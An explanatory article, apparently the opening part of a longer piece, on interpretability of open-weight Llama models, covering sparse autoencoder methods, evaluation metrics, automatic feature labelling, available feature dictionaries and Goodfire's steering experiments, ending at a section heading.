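# Interpretability of Open-Weight Language Models: What Sparse Features and Related Tools Reveal, and What They Leave Unexplained

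## What can outsiders see when a model's weights are public?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of text rather than choosing them by hand. People cannot tell why the model answered a question as it did just by looking at these numbers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by studying how the model works internally.

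Most of that work requires access to the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an interface that returns little besides text. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, record every intermediate number and change any of them. Models released this way are called open-weight. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.

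### One token through Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has about eight billion weights and 32 layers. When someone gives it the text "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. The model then looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, "is" gets the same list it would get in any other sentence.

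That list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 interpretability papers, write the two steps as x′ = x + attention(x), followed by x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). They omit normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the algebra readable.

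Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads. Each head uses its query and key weights to compare the vector at the current position with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, producing scores that sum to one. Its value and output weights determine what it copies from the positions with high scores. At the position of "is", for instance, a head might give "France" a high score and add something about France to that position's vector. The scores also depend on word order, because Llama rotates the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position.

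The MLP processes each position separately and has 14,336 neurons per layer in this model. Each neuron has two sets of weights. The model compares the first set with the incoming vector and adds the second to the stream in proportion to the strength of the match. Llama's neurons also have a multiplying gate, but this description still roughly applies. Some researchers therefore describe the MLP as a memory with keys and values. In this description, if the vector contains the pattern for "capital" and "France", a few neurons add something that favours "Paris".

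After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token ("Paris" if it is correct), appends it to the text and starts again.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus 64 additions, two per layer. A researcher can therefore estimate how much each addition raised the score of "Paris", although the rescaling step makes these estimates less exact.

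The weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text, differ for each text. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons across its layers, so a 1,000-token text produces about 459 million neuron activations, not counting the residual stream.

### What the download contains and what it lacks

With the weights on disk, a researcher can save any of these numbers or overwrite them halfway through a run, and can do so millions of times without asking permission or being blocked by a usage policy. Another laboratory can download the same file and check the result, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Access through a hosted service is less durable. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public demo in September 2024 that let people inspect and alter Llama 3 8B as they chatted with it.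 By February 2026 the company had deprecated both the demo and its programming interface, but anyone who had downloaded the Llama weights could continue working with the model.

The missing information is mostly about how the model was made. For Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2024, the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry records that Meta describes the training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". There is no datasheet, and the code repository covers running the model but not training it. Meta also did not publish a base version, which is the model before it was trained to be a chat assistant. The licence is Meta's own, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not recognise it.

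These omissions limit what outsiders can conclude from an interpretability result. Someone who finds that Llama 3.3 70B represents a concept in a certain way cannot look up the training texts it learned the concept from, or rule out that the training data included the test questions. Nobody outside Meta can see when the representation appeared, because that requires intermediate checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). Outsiders also cannot compare the network before and after chat training without the base model. That comparison is possible for Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta released both a base and a chat version.

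EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models come with data, code and checkpoints, but few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### Why readable numbers are not an explanation

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher with access to every activation still can't label each neuron with one meaning and read off the model's reasoning from which ones are active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one in a small test model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron has a value of 3.2 on some token tells a researcher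 very little about what the model is doing there.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed the idea using tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A flat sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three arrows, each representing a concept, if they are 120 degrees apart. When concept A alone is present, it measures 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the arrows for B and C. A network that discards negative values recovers A perfectly. When A and B are present together, each measures only 0.5, half its original value. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the concepts seldom occur together.

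Storing more concepts than there are dimensions becomes far more practical as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If 40 other concepts are active at the same time, their overlaps add up to noise of roughly 0.1 against a signal of 1, which a network can tolerate. With 4,000 active at once, the noise is as large as the signal. A residual stream the size of Llama 3.1 8B's could in principle hold many more than 4,096 concepts, as long as only a few dozen are active on any one token.

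Whether real models do this is less certain than the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues treat superposition as an established phenomenon. Goodfire, which built its tool on the idea, was more careful and called it "still largely an intuition" with limited evidence outside toy models. That caution seems right, because superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons researchers observe. A simpler one is that a model has exactly as many concepts as dimensions, but the concepts lie at an angle to the neurons, which would also make every neuron look like a mixture. The hypothesis remains in dispute, but it has shaped the field's main tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

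### Probing, steering and ablation

Nearly every experiment on activations combines three operations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations of Llama 3.1 8B encode which language a text is written in.

She could start with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. She runs a thousand French and a thousand English sentences through the model, saves the residual stream x at layer 15, and fits 4,096 coefficients w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for French and negative for English. If the probe also correctly classifies sentences it was not trained on, the activation contains information about the language, but this does not show that the model uses that information. The probe may even be detecting something that tends to occur with French, such as accented letters.

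Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Here she would replace x with x + αw while the model answers an English question, and increase α until the answer changes. If the answer comes out in French, the direction affects behaviour, which the probe could not show. If α is too large, the answer is gibberish.

Ablation is the removal of a component or feature to see what changes. She scales w to length one, calls it u, and replaces x with x − (x·u)u, so that nothing is left along that direction. If the model can no longer continue a French text but still handles English well, that is evidence it relied on the direction for French.

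When Goodfire steered Llama 3 8B by changing SAE features in the residual stream at layer 19, some features reliably changed the output, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. The company guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so a change at layer 19 affects only part of them. Goodfire could usually turn a behaviour on with one feature but often needed several to prevent a behaviour, even when it pushed the features below zero instead of just removing them. Two likely reasons were near-duplicate features and self-repair, in which the rest of the network makes up for a missing part. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was unused.

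### Why so many studies use Llama

Outsiders could study Llama models that were close to the best available when they were released. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, reached a level that the best closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks Llama 3.3 70B 12th of 83 models at its release on its *Llama 3.3 70B* page. The smaller models were also affordable to run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes, and a university group can rent hardware with that much memory.

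After that, the choice reinforced itself, because SAEs are expensive to train and a group that finds one ready-made will generally use it. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, followed its work on Llama 3 8B with an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, produced Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained its own for the same model. Transluce, another nonprofit, generated written descriptions of the model's neurons. Much of this is on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform founded by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, where visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions and steer models in a browser. University groups wrote much of the remaining literature. The survey by Zhang and colleagues alone has contributors from more than a dozen institutions.

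Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to mixed reviews, and later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). VentureBeat reports that the episode apparently prompted Mark Zuckerberg to reorganise Meta's AI work that summer under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept the weights closed. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes it as small enough to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. In October, Meta released a much larger open-weight model, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active on any given token, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable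 US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

The Llama models are now far behind the leading models. Llama 3.3 70B scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 173 for the best model, and ranks 176th of 247. By comparison, Mozilla cites an average gap between open and closed models of 8 points on that index, or about four months. Unlike today's leading models, Llama 3.3 70B is a text-only model that answers without an extended chain of reasoning first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* profile.

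The strongest open-weight models have stayed much closer to the leading closed models. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The gap can look larger when measured in benchmark points. After Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its intelligence index in October, the leading closed model scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points. The previous version had shown a gap of 3.

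Muse Spark Open would be the natural successor to Llama as a research subject, and Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that its licence allows internal research. But it is awkward to study because it takes up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a hundred times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Meta also gave the open version additional safety training, so it is not quite the same model that Meta runs in its own products. Meta's strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, remain closed. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue included recent Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek models but no Muse model, and its newest entry from Meta was Llama 3.3 70B.

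## How does a sparse autoencoder turn activations into features?

An SAE is trained on a language model's activations. To collect them, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activation at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 19. Each token supplies one training example, which for Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Neighbouring tokens tend to have related activations, so Goodfire shuffled the examples before training on them. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, that was trained on activations from 500 million tokens. At two bytes per number, that many activations would fill about four terabytes.

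### Encoding and decoding

Call one of these activations h. The encoder turns h into a list of coefficients z, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder uses the coefficients to build a copy of h, written ĥ:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by h measures how well h matches each row, and b_enc adds a constant to each result. The function f then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest SAEs, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The smaller SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024) have 32,768 features, of which about 50 have a coefficient above zero on a typical token.

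The decoder matrix, W_dec, has one column per feature. Each column is a direction in activation space and has as many numbers as h. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's coefficient, adds up the results and adds a fixed vector, b_dec, to produce the reconstruction, ĥ. The reconstruction error is h − ĥ.

Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make this quantity small, on average, over all the saved activations:

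loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With the squared error alone, an SAE could reconstruct h perfectly by copying its numbers, and its features would be no easier to read than the neurons. The penalty pushes the SAE to describe each activation with only a few features. Researchers hope that the features that work best across millions of activations are the ones the language model itself uses, but the loss doesn't directly reward this. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of the right structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity.

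### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each direction has length one. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero.

For the activation h = (1.3, 1.5), the first two features score 1.3 and 1.5. The third scores 1.3 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.98. If the SAE may use only one feature, the third is the best choice. It gives ĥ = 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584) and leaves an error of (0.112, −0.084). The error's squared length is 0.0196, or about 0.5% of h's 3.94. The first feature alone would miss 57%, and the second alone 43%.

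The first two features together would reproduce h exactly. Suppose the first stands for "capital city", the second for "France" and the third for "Paris". The SAE could then describe h nearly perfectly with "Paris" alone, or perfectly with "capital city" and "France" together. The sparsity setting determines which description it uses. This arithmetic doesn't show which description matches the way the language model works.

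Overlapping directions also make encoding harder. If the SAE kept the two highest scores, 1.98 and 1.5, it would count the second coordinate twice and produce (1.188, 3.084), missing 64%. To correct for the overlap, training has to give the encoder weights that differ from the decoder's directions. Because the encoder makes only one pass over each activation, it can still miss the combination that a slower search would find.

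### From penalties to thresholds

Early SAEs, including the one Goodfire trained on Llama 3 8B, use an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the coefficients. It is easy to train with, but it makes the coefficients too small, because shrinking a coefficient lowers the penalty even when the feature is the right one. With λ = 0.6 in the example above, the loss is lowest when the third feature's coefficient is 1.68 instead of 1.98. This raises the missing share of h from 0.5% to 2.8%.

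The L1 penalty also does nothing to discourage duplicates. Two identical features with coefficients of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one with a coefficient of 1, which Goodfire suggested as the reason for the near-duplicate features in its SAE. An SAE can also halve a feature's penalty without changing ĥ by doubling the length of its decoder column and halving its coefficient. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every column at length one. Others don't, so a coefficient of 5 can add a much larger vector to ĥ in one dictionary than in another.

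In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK method, developed at OpenAI, keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero and trains on squared error alone. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ, and no penalty shrinks the coefficients. For the same number of active features, TopK SAEs reproduced the activations of GPT-2 small more accurately than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

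TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated its activation is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. In a batch of 1,000 tokens with an average of 64 features each, the SAE keeps the 64,000 highest scores, whichever tokens they come from. This improved reconstruction on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. After training, the SAE uses a fixed cut-off so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

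JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, θ. A score below θ becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold of 1.6 on every feature removes the 1.3 and the 1.5 and keeps the 1.98. An ordinary ReLU could remove those two scores only if the encoder subtracted 1.5 from every score, which would also reduce the 1.98 to 0.48.

JumpReLU training still uses a penalty, but it adds λ to the loss for each active feature, regardless of the size of its coefficient. Training nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, but a tiny change in θ usually switches no feature on or off, which leaves no direction in which to move θ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the average loss over many activations, which does change smoothly with θ. It estimates the slope of that average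 from the scores that fall in a narrow window around θ. If keeping a feature in those borderline cases lowers the squared error by less than λ on average, the threshold goes up.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reproduced activations at least as well as TopK, and its features were about as easy to interpret. But both methods produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. Goodfire gave this as its reason for staying with ReLU and L1 in 2024. In an SAE with 131,000 features, fewer than 80 (under 0.06%) were active this often. But 79 features that are each active on a tenth of tokens would account for about eight of the active features on a typical token.

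Every method also has to deal with features that stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in the last ten million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a second training objective that trains dead features to reproduce the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, were dead.

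### L0 and explained variance

L0, the average number of features active on one token, measures how short the descriptions are. It does not measure whether anyone can understand them. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstructions match:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The sums run over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned h̄ would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1.

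Published figures do not all use this baseline. *Llama Scope* compares the error with the squared length of h itself, as the example above did, which can make the same SAE look better. If the average activation in the example were (1, 1), h would differ from it by (0.3, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.34. The error of 0.0196 would be 5.8% of that, compared with 0.5% of the squared length of h. Explained variance figures from two collections are comparable only if both use the same baseline.

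A good score on both measures doesn't guarantee useful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a feature for every possible direction, so it could reproduce each activation perfectly with a single feature. In two dimensions, 360 directions spaced one degree apart are enough to keep the error below 0.01%. Each feature would indicate only the activation's approximate direction, such as 49 degrees.

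A more demanding test is to replace h with ĥ while the language model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. Goodfire divides the increase in the model's loss by the increase from replacing the activation with zeros, so a perfect score is 0. Most papers subtract this ratio from 1, so a perfect score is 1, or 100%. Gao and colleagues consider this scale too generous, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

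### Automatic labels

Training gives each feature a number but no label. A person could read examples for a few hundred features, but hardly for 100,000, so researchers have a language model write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), mostly at EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

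If the labelling model gets only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it tends to write a specific label that fits them but misses weaker cases. Excerpts from the whole range of activations can lead to a label so broad that it fits almost anything. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context are likely to get a bad label either way.

To test a label, Paulo and colleagues gave it to a language model along with 200 other excerpts. The feature was active in half of them, including ten from each tenth of its range of strengths. In their "detection" test, the model uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test. For one feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, a label about feminine pronouns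 and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A layer 0 label about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts scored 0.68 and 0.56.

An older test, simulation, has the model predict the feature's strength on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. It costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing. It also usually uses only excerpts in which the feature is active, so labels that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

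Detection is fairly easy when the excerpts are random. The label "legal text" is enough to tell a contract from a recipe, even if the feature is active only on termination clauses. Goodfire therefore ran a harder test on its Llama 3 8B features. It took the ten features with the most similar labels and had a language model pick the right excerpt out of four. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen text as moderate evidence, and success against counterexamples and similar features as stronger evidence.

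All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. For such cases, they steer the model with the feature and measure whether the resulting text makes a proposed label easier to predict than ordinary output does. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average. Similarly, Goodfire found that many of the most influential features in Llama 3 8B were active on punctuation or on the special tokens that separate turns in a chat, and Claude labelled them as being about those tokens instead of the information stored there.

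The labels people find online often have no score. On Neuronpedia, feature 45,033 of Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has the label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres". For another feature of the same SAE, Neuronpedia displays the labelling model's deliberations about wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote both. Readers will probably not rely on labels like these, but a fluent label may be no more accurate. Neuronpedia labels feature 1,908 in layer 19 of Llama Scope "structured data related to user policies and permissions", also without a score. The paper *Llama Scope* used GPT-4o to write labels and found about 10% of features uninterpretable.

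Newer methods treat the first label as a hypothesis. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations, write prompts to test them and revise them. This gave better labels than a single attempt for Gemma 2 models, but the researchers did not test Llama. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions in a small structured language instead of free text. These were as accurate as ordinary labels, but shorter and more consistent.

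### Changing one feature and nothing else

To steer a model with a feature, or to ablate it, a researcher changes the coefficients from z to some new list z′. She could then decode z′ and put the result in place of h. But this also throws away the reconstruction error, so the model loses everything the SAE failed to reproduce at the same moment as the feature changes. The remedy is to add the error e = h − ĥ back in:

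h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

The constant b_dec and all the unchanged features cancel out, which leaves the original activation plus the intended change.

The two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong if the researcher drops the reconstruction error. Suppose the researcher doubles the third feature, from 1.98 to 3.96. The activation becomes (2.488, 3.084) with the error kept and (2.376, 3.168) without it, which is almost the same. Now suppose a later layer reads the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the third feature. The original activation has a value of 0.14 along that direction. Doubling the feature leaves that value unchanged if the error is kept, but dropping the error reduces it to 0. If the model's answer depends on that value, the answer will change, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the change to doubling the feature.

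She can catch the mistake by inserting the unedited reconstruction. The signal still disappears, so the feature can't be responsible. Lamsiyah and colleagues list such null edits among the controls this kind of experiment needs. In a real model the error has thousands of dimensions, and its contents matter enough that researchers study them in their own right.

If the SAE captured only part of a concept, the rest is in the error e, and an ablation that preserves e leaves it in place. An edit can also produce an activation unlike any the model would normally have, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Goodfire limited this risk in its Llama 3 8B demo by keeping each coefficient between the highest value it had recorded for that feature and the negative of that value. The encoder never produces negative coefficients, but setting one by hand can block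 a feature.

The researcher also needs a way to find candidates for editing among tens of thousands of features. Goodfire took the token the model had chosen and calculated how quickly its score, minus the average score of all tokens, would change with each feature's coefficient. Subtracting the average filters out features that raise every token's score equally. Goodfire then added up the results for each feature over all positions in the text, and the features with the highest totals became the candidates.

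### The main dictionaries for Llama

*Llama Scope* has the widest coverage, with 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B Base. There are two widths at each of four sites in all 32 layers. Three of the sites are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The dictionaries at the fourth site are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing an activation, so 192 of the 256 are strictly SAEs. OpenMOSS trained with TopK and k = 50 but converted the results to JumpReLU for release, which is why Neuronpedia lists them as JumpReLU.

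Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, introduced one SAE for each chat model. Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and judged them partly by how well they could steer a model's behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated, from 0 to 10, how well the model behaved as intended when steered, for example, to talk like a pirate or sound anxious.

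| Dictionary | Model | Where | Training text | Features | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B Base | Every layer, four sites | SlimPajama (mostly web text) | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 in training |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 19 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Not stated | 91 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 50 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 65,536 | 121 |
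| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream and MLP | RedPajama-v2 (mostly web text) | About 262,000 | Under 60 |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 8 | 35% chat, 64% general text, 1% examples of misalignment | 131,072 | 64 |

Neuronpedia's *fall update* describes another set of sparse autoencoders, by the researcher Andy Arditi, for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at seven layers from 3 to 27. Neuronpedia lists 131,072 features for the one at layer 19, which people can compare with Goodfire's autoencoder at the same layer of the same model.

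Every block adds to the residual stream, which makes the stream a natural place to monitor or steer a model. Goodfire chose a single layer about 60% of the way through each model, which takes less compute than covering every layer. Finding which block added a piece of information requires dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs, which *Llama Scope* provides at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for residual stream features scored slightly better than labels for MLP features.

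The training text determines which features an SAE can learn. In Goodfire's experiments with Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained on web text or on a non-chat model produced interesting features that worked less well in chat. Goodfire's explanation was that many features that control response style are active on the special tokens in a chat, which web pages don't contain. *Llama Scope* found that its SAEs transfer to the Instruct version of the model they were trained on. These findings are compatible because an SAE can reproduce most of a chat model's activations and still lack the few features that matter most for steering it.

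When Goodfire trained on a mix of chat and web text, more features died or became very rare, and the rest were worse for steering. Goodfire suspected that each feature had received too little training, in which case more data would help. Wide dictionaries can also contain features that are active only on text similar to their training data. Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of web text, split into 256-token pieces, and found that 15% of the features were never active, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

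Goodfire does not state how many features its 70B SAE has, but the file size indicates the number. The page for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists 4.3 gigabytes of 32-bit numbers. Activations in Llama's 70B models have 8,192 dimensions, so an encoder and decoder for 65,536 features would take up 4.29 gigabytes. Neuronpedia has a page for feature 65,498, which is consistent with that total. The SAE therefore has eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, the same ratio as in the smaller *Llama Scope* SAEs. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used SAEs for Llama 3.1 70B with only as many features as dimensions. That leaves little room to separate concepts if the superposition hypothesis is right.

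A wider dictionary has room for more specific features, and in the tests by Paulo and colleagues wider SAEs had better label scores. It can also reproduce activations more accurately at the same L0. Raising L0 improves accuracy too, but makes each description longer. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their SAEs for GPT-4, going from 32,768 to 131,072 features at an L0 of 50 lowers the unexplained share of the variance from about 0.45 to 0.39. Keeping 32,768 features and raising L0 to 121 lowers it to about 0.40. The figures for Llama would be different, but Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same accuracy. Goodfire's 70B SAE has half as many features as the larger *Llama Scope* ones, for a model almost nine times the size, so its higher L0 may partly make up for its lack of width.

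Goodfire also removed what it called toxic features from both SAEs before releasing them, as the 8B and 70B model cards disclose. Safety researchers can ask the company for the removed features. In the public files, whatever those features contributed to an activation is part of the reconstruction error, so a search for a feature for harmful content may find nothing even if the original SAE had one.

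## What has been found inside Llama models?

The evidence for what researchers have found in Llama models ranges from labels that nobody has tested to experiments that change the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade such evidence claim by claim, with separate scales for what a feature means and for what it does in the model. Putting those two scales together gives a ladder with four levels:

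- Label: a description fits the examples that somebody selected in order to write it.
- Prediction: the description, or a probe, is also right about text that played no part in producing it.
- Intervention: changing the feature or direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.
- Mechanism: further tests show that the unmodified model uses the feature, and through which parts it affects the answer.

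An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, so mechanism is a separate level. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), and an activation with only two numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose the first number is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would switch the answer to French if it rose. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71). French text has a value of 0.71 along it and English text −0.71, so the direction separates the two languages perfectly. She then adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) to the English activation to give it the French value, which changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer switches to French, but only because the second number rose, which never happens in normal use.

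### Goodfire's map of Llama 3.3 70B

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) published an interactive map of the features in Goodfire's SAE for that model. They drew the map with UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. They give the SAE's position only as an intermediate layer. The SAE that Goodfire released the following month reads the residual stream at layer 50.

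The map has a cluster for biomedical knowledge and several each for physics and programming. Features for placeholders, citations and name prefixes, which all relate to names, sit near one another. A large and detailed cluster covers letters and speech sounds. Another contains features labelled with finely distinguished types of behaviour. McGrath and colleagues found this range surprisingly broad for an SAE trained only on chat data.

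Many features for formatting tokens, and for text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, lie far from other features as single points or small groups. McGrath and colleagues suggest that because activations on special tokens are often very large, the features that reconstruct them may be large too, which would put them far from the rest. Alternatively, they suggest that the model and the SAE may have memorised these passages because they recur so often.

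All of this evidence depends on the features' labels. The map shows that the SAE learned similar vectors for features with related labels, which is a reason to trust the labels for whole regions more than the label of any one feature. It does not show that the model treats two neighbouring features differently. McGrath and colleagues had not yet verified that the behaviour features have distinct effects, and some of the fine distinctions could exist only because the labelling model described near-duplicate features in different words.

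The map is also incomplete because Goodfire removed harmful features, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Together with dead features, these made up about 3.5% of the 70B SAE and about 30% of the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Steering Llama to talk like a pirate

McGrath and colleagues used steering to test a pirate-speech feature from this SAE, raising its value while they asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy. Claude then rated each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

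At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the rating rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model had converted quantities into nautical units such as knots and shrunk them to much more ordinary sizes. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the answer still got a high rating.

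Claude had followed Goodfire's instructions, which did not include checking facts. A steering score therefore measures only the qualities named in the grader's instructions, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that people still need to read the outputs.

The experiment reaches the intervention level for speaking style, although it demonstrates the effect on only one question. The damage to the facts is harder to interpret. Strong steering in any direction might impair the model's recall, or the feature might represent more of the pirate persona than the accent, as the knots suggest. McGrath and colleagues do not know the mechanism. Steering with a random feature at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

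### The assistant as one character among many

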